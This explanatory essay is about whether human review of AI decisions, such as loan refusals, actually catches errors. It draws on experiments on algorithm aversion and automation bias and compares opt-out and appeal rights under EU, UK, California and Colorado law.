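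The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. These interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole group, but their answers may help explain why a warning was not enough.

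EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This would help because each choice of a man over a woman may look reasonable on its own, and a pattern appears only when someone counts the choices.

### Why a reviewer reassures people

In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI system to plan treatment. One uses the plans automatically, and in the other a doctor reviews them. Most people would probably trust the second hospital more. The article reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks.

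People have this preference because they expect a doctor to notice mistakes, show empathy and consider their circumstances. They also assume they can ask the doctor for an explanation, try to change the doctor's mind and hold someone responsible if things go wrong. These assumptions may hold in some hospitals but not in others. For example, a doctor cannot explain DocBot's plan without seeing how DocBot reached it, and persuading the doctor does not help if the doctor has no power to change the plan.

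In a hypothetical example from In-Mind, DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. If the doctor approves every plan, the hospital is still right 90% of the time. If the doctor overrules DocBot whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 80%. Patients might trust either arrangement more than DocBot alone, although the first is no more accurate and the second is less accurate. The hospital does better than 90% only if the doctor can tell when to overrule DocBot.

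The same effect can mislead the managers who buy a system. If a supplier says "a human always makes the final decision", a bank may test the model less thoroughly because it expects its officers to catch errors. The officers may assume the bank tested the model before buying it.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct a wrong output, a reviewer has to see evidence of the error, understand it, have time to examine it, be able to change the decision and be willing to do so. If each of these five conditions holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the reviewer corrects only about 33% of the errors (0.8⁵).

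The EDPS paper describes cases in which each of these conditions was missing.

| Condition | Case |
|---|---|
| Information | Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Its display made it hard for advisers to judge whether a result fitted the person. |
| Competence | In Spain's Basque Country, judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner. |
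| Time | Social media moderators often have only seconds to assess a post that an automated system has flagged. |
| Authority | When an algorithm set British exam grades in 2020, an outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it. |
| No penalty | Some managers at the Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. |

Article 26 mentions competence and authority, but not time or protection from penalties, unless "necessary support" covers them. If a bank lets its officers override the AI but requires a written justification only when they do, it makes agreeing the easier choice. The bank could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the officer agreed.

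Removing penalties may not be enough if the organisation rewards the wrong thing. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often sent debt notices without adequate checks. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory stop them. But managers set targets for the number of notices issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review. The EDPS paper therefore adds another condition, "fitting intentions", which means that the reviewer tries to prevent harm.

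Some organisations add a second reviewer, but each reviewer may then leave the checking to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, and they recommended defining each person's role more clearly.

### Why the override rate is not enough

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessment in 95% of cases. This could mean that they approved its assessments without thinking, or that the system was usually right.

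Suppose a lending model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides all 50 wrong recommendations | 5% | 0 |
| Overrides 25 wrong and 25 correct ones | 5% | 50 |
| Overrides 50 at random | 5% | 95 on average |
| Never overrides | 0% | 50 |

The first three reviewers have the same override rate, but one removes every error and another nearly doubles the number of errors. The second reviewer does no better than the one who never overrides anything.

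A very low rate of disagreement is still a reason to look more closely, especially if the system is known to make many errors. But a minimum rate would be a bad target. Green notes that European and British guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation that wanted to avoid this classification could tell its staff to disagree more, and the easiest way for staff to meet the target would be to reject correct outputs.

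### Tests that show whether review works

A regulator could check oversight with a list of questions, such as whether the reviewer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that an organisation could pass such a checklist even if its reviewers never caught an error. A regulator could instead have reviewers oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

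A bank can do this safely with past loans whose outcomes it knows. It should compare the AI alone with officers who review its recommendations. The officer in the earlier example, who got 882 answers right, would look useful compared with unaided colleagues but not with the model. The bank has no outcomes for refused applicants, so it would need experts to judge a sample of those files without seeing the AI's recommendation.

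The bank can also test how much the recommendation influences its officers. The EDPS paper suggests having reviewers record their own decision before they see the recommendation, at least where there is time. Alternatively, the bank can give two groups of officers the same past files, with correct recommendations for one group and false ones for the other. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second decide correctly, the officers are mostly following the recommendation rather than examining the file.

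Planted errors, described in the previous section, can test reviewers during ordinary work. Airport security has long used this method. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, then immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS paper presents the method as a way to keep people alert as well as to measure their performance.

Good tests take a lot of work. A bank would need about 290 planted errors for each version of a screen to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version raises the share of errors caught from 70% to 80%. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the system or the staff change. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. They warn that without agreed standards, an organisation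 could defend almost any arrangement as compliant.

The opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure. A bank that tests only in the first week, when everyone is careful, could get a good result that no longer holds six months later.

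Audits of real decisions can reveal what these tests miss, such as whether officers override refusals more often for some groups of applicants than for others. The EDPS paper recommends checking a larger share of the cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. But an audit finds errors only after the decision has taken effect, and people whose files are not sampled may never learn of an error in their case.

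If reviewers do badly in these tests, the bank can give them more time or better information and test them again. If they still miss most errors, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and decide whether the model is good enough to use without it.

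## Opting out of AI and appealing to a person

Audits that sample decisions do not help a rejected loan applicant whose file was not sampled. That applicant may want a person to reconsider the refusal, or may not have wanted a model to judge the application at all. An employee such as a loan officer might also want to change one of the model's outputs, or refuse to work with the model. A bank can allow any one of these without allowing the others.

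### Changing an output

In 2018 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well real high-school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. Before starting, most of them chose between using the model's predictions and their own. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's predictions if they chose to use them.

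| Experiment | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (288 people) | Nothing | 32% |
| First | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| First | Half the predictions, by any amount | 73% |
| Second (816 people) | Nothing | 47% |
| Second | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

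People wanted some control over the predictions but hardly seemed to mind how little they got. Those who could change predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 5 on average.

People want control over advice from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment, letting participants make small changes to the predictions raised the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

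A third experiment, with 818 people, measured how changing the model's predictions affected accuracy. In the second of two rounds, people who could change them by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who could change them freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. People chose their own method in that round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, unlimited changes also made predictions worse than the model's own, while limited changes made no clear difference.

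*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. Among participants who could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change them. Showing people how the model worked made much less difference. Of those who saw its logic, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

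Letting people change the model's predictions without limit did no clear harm in this experiment compared with limiting their changes. One reason may be that everyone in the unlimited group saw the predictions, whereas people in the other groups who chose not to use the model never saw them. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so some of them probably corrected its mistakes.

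*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a smaller effect on uptake and a clearer loss of accuracy. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted test results with help from either an algorithm or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and seven percentage points more often when they could change it. Their changes made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors.

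Letting people change a model's predictions can reduce error, depending on what they would do otherwise. Suppose a model is wrong by 18 points on average and officers working alone by 24.5. If changes aren't allowed and only 32% of officers use the model, with the rest ignoring it, the average error is 22.4. If changes are allowed and 76% use it, the average is 20.3, even if their changes raise the model's error to 19. If the bank could make everyone use the model unchanged, the average would be 18. Allowing changes therefore helps most where use is voluntary, though people in the third experiment who had to accept the model's predictions were also less satisfied.

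None of the participants in these experiments had information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may do harm when people have such information, as some of the merchants and child-welfare workers described earlier did.

The method also suits decisions about amounts better than yes-or-no decisions, because an officer can make a small change to a credit limit but not to a refusal. The bank could let officers adjust the predicted chance of repayment by a few points, but this would change the decision only for borderline applicants.

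### Refusing to use a tool

An officer who can override every recommendation may still have to open the tool, read its output and give a reason for disagreeing. Nobody appears to have counted how many employees have a right to refuse to use AI at all.

After a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood writers won a 2023 agreement that barred studios from requiring them to use AI software such as ChatGPT. Under the agreement, negotiated by the Writers Guild of America, writers could use it if the studio agreed. Most employees have no union contract like this and depend on their employer's policy.

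Some employers require staff to use AI instead of letting them opt out. In 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who had no good reason for missing a deadline to start using AI coding tools. Some managers at other companies now consider AI use in performance appraisals. WalkMe's survey found that many employees bypass their company's AI tools, but it doesn't show whether their employers allowed this.

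The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can decline to use it in a particular case. That power exists to protect the people affected by the decision, so it would not excuse someone from using the system because they object to AI in general.

Employees have clearer rights when AI is used to make decisions about them than when they are told to use it in their work. California's new rules, described below, cover hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work, and Colorado's rules count employees as consumers. A loan officer may therefore be able to challenge the use of AI to set their bonus, but not an instruction to use an AI lending model.

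One argument for giving staff a right to refuse to use AI is that an officer who must sign a rejection and answer for it has a fair claim to decide how to reach it. Officers who work without the model also keep their skills in practice. But applicants don't choose their officer, and if the model is more accurate than the officers, applicants whose officer refuses to use it receive more wrong decisions. A bank could limit the right to kinds of application where officers have a better record than the model. The experiments on changing outputs cannot show whether a right to refuse would make staff more or less willing to use AI, because no participant was defying an employer.

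### The law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision.

There are three exceptions. An organisation can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

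Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can use a model for every application and stay outside it if an officer takes a meaningful part in each decision. Sele and Chugunova note that commentators disagree about how effective Article 22 is.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the bank could still have said that a person made the decision, and the applicant would have had no protection from either company. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

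In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would make it easier for a bank to automate lending decisions, though applicants could still contest the result. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. A separate amendment, which postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 22 unchanged.

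The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For an ordinary loan decision, the reform largely replaces a ban that had exceptions with a right to complain afterwards.

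### One applicant in California and Colorado

Suppose the applicant who changed jobs two months ago applies for a loan in February 2027. A model recommends refusal because of an interruption in earnings, but the applicant has a letter from the new employer that was not in the model's input.

California's rules on automated decisions cover "significant decisions", which include granting or refusing a loan, according to Mayer Brown's *Updates to the CCPA Regulations* (2026). But they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a loan officer meets these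 conditions, the applicant has no right to opt out. The agency explains that it wanted to regulate the use of this technology without human involvement, which is riskier.

Lenders also benefit from an exemption in the state's privacy act, which does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Mayer Brown mentions this exemption when discussing security audits, but it is in the privacy act itself, so it also limits the rules on automated decisions. The federal law covers information that people give a lender to get a loan for personal, family or household purposes. Someone applying for a car loan would therefore probably have no right to opt out or appeal under these rules, even though the rules name lending. Federal credit law would still entitle them to the reasons for a refusal.

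The exemption might not cover a loan for the applicant's own small business. If the rules applied and the model decided alone, the bank would have to give notice before using the model, offer an opt-out and answer questions about its use. Banks that already use such models must comply by 1 January 2027.

The bank does not have to offer the opt-out if it gives the applicant a right to appeal to a qualified person who can reverse the decision, according to the National Law Review. It also needs no opt-out for technology it uses only to prevent fraud, detect security incidents or protect physical safety. Some hiring and admission decisions are also exempt.

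The bank might still use AI on the application after the applicant opts out. California's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes a model that only informs an officer's decision, so the bank could apparently give the case to an officer who looks at the same score, as long as the officer really reviews the file.

In Colorado, applicants cannot opt out, but they have a stronger claim after the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI act that had never taken effect. It applies whenever an AI output "materially influences" an important decision. An AI recommendation that an officer considers can be enough, so adding a human reviewer does not remove the applicant's rights.

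The procedure has several steps:

1. Before using the model, the bank must give notice of it. A prominent public notice near the point where people apply is sufficient.
2. Within 30 days of refusing the loan, the bank must describe the decision and the model's part in it in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to request details such as the model's name, its developer and the kinds of data used.
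3. The applicant can ask how to correct factual errors in the data. This does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
4. The applicant can request "meaningful human review", which the bank must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the model's output. The employer's letter is the kind of evidence the reviewer should consider. But the act sets no deadline for the review and does not define "commercially reasonable", so a bank might argue that an hour of an officer's time is too expensive for a $500 loan.

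Colorado's act has no general exemption for lenders. A bank can combine the required information with the notice it already sends under federal credit law, but only if the combined notice also meets the state's requirements. Most of the act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado law count as complying.

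An applicant whose bank ignores the request cannot sue under the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the bank 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

The attorney general must also write more detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The National Law Review warns that the rules may arrive close to that date. A legal challenge by the AI developer x.AI could delay the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

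Morrison Foerster (2026) describes California's rights as proactive because people can use them whatever the outcome, whereas Colorado's main rights apply after an adverse decision. The EU and UK rules combine the two approaches.

| Law | Which decisions it covers | Can people avoid automation beforehand? | Can they get human review afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated ones, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
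| UK, after the 2025 reform | Those without meaningful human involvement | Mostly no | Yes |
| California, from January 2027 | Those without qualified human involvement | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or another exception applies | If the business offers it in place of an opt-out |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Those an AI output materially influences | No | Yes, as far as commercially reasonable |

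None of the four guarantees a decision in which AI plays no part.

### Are opt-outs better than appeals?

The main argument for an opt-out is that people may reasonably refuse to let a machine judge them, even accurately. An appeal comes too late to honour that refusal, because the machine has already made or influenced the decision. An opt-out works only if the human route is a real alternative. If an automated loan decision takes a minute and a loan officer takes six weeks, an applicant who needs a deposit for a flat has little choice.

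Opt-outs might also make people more willing to accept AI, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments that let people change an algorithm's output involved its users, not the people it judged. An opt-out would also let loan applicants leave the automated process without giving them any influence over its decision. A bank could test the effect directly by offering an opt-out to a random half of new applicants and comparing how many in each group complete their applications, complain or go elsewhere.

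The staff time needed for human decisions depends on how many people ask for them. Suppose a bank receives 5,000 loan applications a month and refuses 1,000, and an officer takes 45 minutes to decide each case. Officers would spend 75 hours a month on these cases if 2% of all applicants opted out of AI, or if 10% of rejected applicants appealed. If 20% of all applicants opted out, the bank would need 750 hours, or about five full-time officers. Appeals limit the risk of such a large workload because people who receive a loan have no reason to appeal.

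A person's decision may also be less accurate. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a theoretical paper on why workers override algorithms too often, cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, so the finding applies more directly to appeals than to cases that officers decide without AI.

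Reviewers on appeal can repeat the model's error. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases, and incorrect AI support affected their judgements. A bank could reduce this risk by having reviewers read the file and the applicant's new evidence before they see the model's output. The California and Colorado definitions of a proper review both seem to allow this order.

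No one knows yet how many people will use these rights, because California's opt-out and Colorado's review have not started. People may find an opt-out hard to use well because they must choose before they know the result. In Yan's experiment with AI permissions, people who could set rules in advance mostly chose to be asked later. By the time applicants can appeal, they know what went wrong, but they may have already given up or borrowed elsewhere.

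Low use would limit what appeals can achieve. Suppose a model refuses loans to 260 people, of whom 60 would have repaid and 200 would have defaulted. If 10% of each group appeal, the reviewer sees 6 people who would have repaid and 20 who would have defaulted. A reviewer who reverses half of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones would approve three people who repay and two who default. Appeals work better if people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If 30% of those who would have repaid appealed, and still 10% of the others, the reviewer would approve nine who repay and two who default. People with new evidence, such as a letter from a new employer, have a reason to appeal, but so do people who are desperate for money.

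People who opt out may differ from those who stay, which makes AI and human review hard to compare. In a hypothetical example, officers do worse than the model on ordinary applications but better on unusual ones.

| Applications | Number | Right if the model decides | Right if an officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 92% | 85% |
| Unusual | 100 | 60% | 75% |

If everyone with an unusual application opts out and nobody else does, the officers are right in 75% of the cases they decide and the model in 92% of its cases. Opting out raises the number of right decisions from 888 to 903, but the bank might conclude from the two percentages that it harms applicants. If 100 applicants opted out at random instead, the number would fall from 888 to about 883. An opt-out can therefore improve decisions or make them worse, depending on who uses it.

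Over time, the model would also be trained on fewer unusual applications. Officers might come to suspect that people who opt out have something to hide. There is no direct evidence on whether either happens.

Sele and Chugunova dealt with a similar problem by giving some participants the source of advice they had not chosen, 40% of the time. A bank cannot do that to applicants who have opted out, and running the model on their files anyway would defeat the purpose of opting out. The bank can have officers and the model judge the same past applications, as in the tests of human review described earlier, and compare how well each does on unusual cases. If officers do better on those, the bank has a reason to send such cases to a person before the applicant asks.
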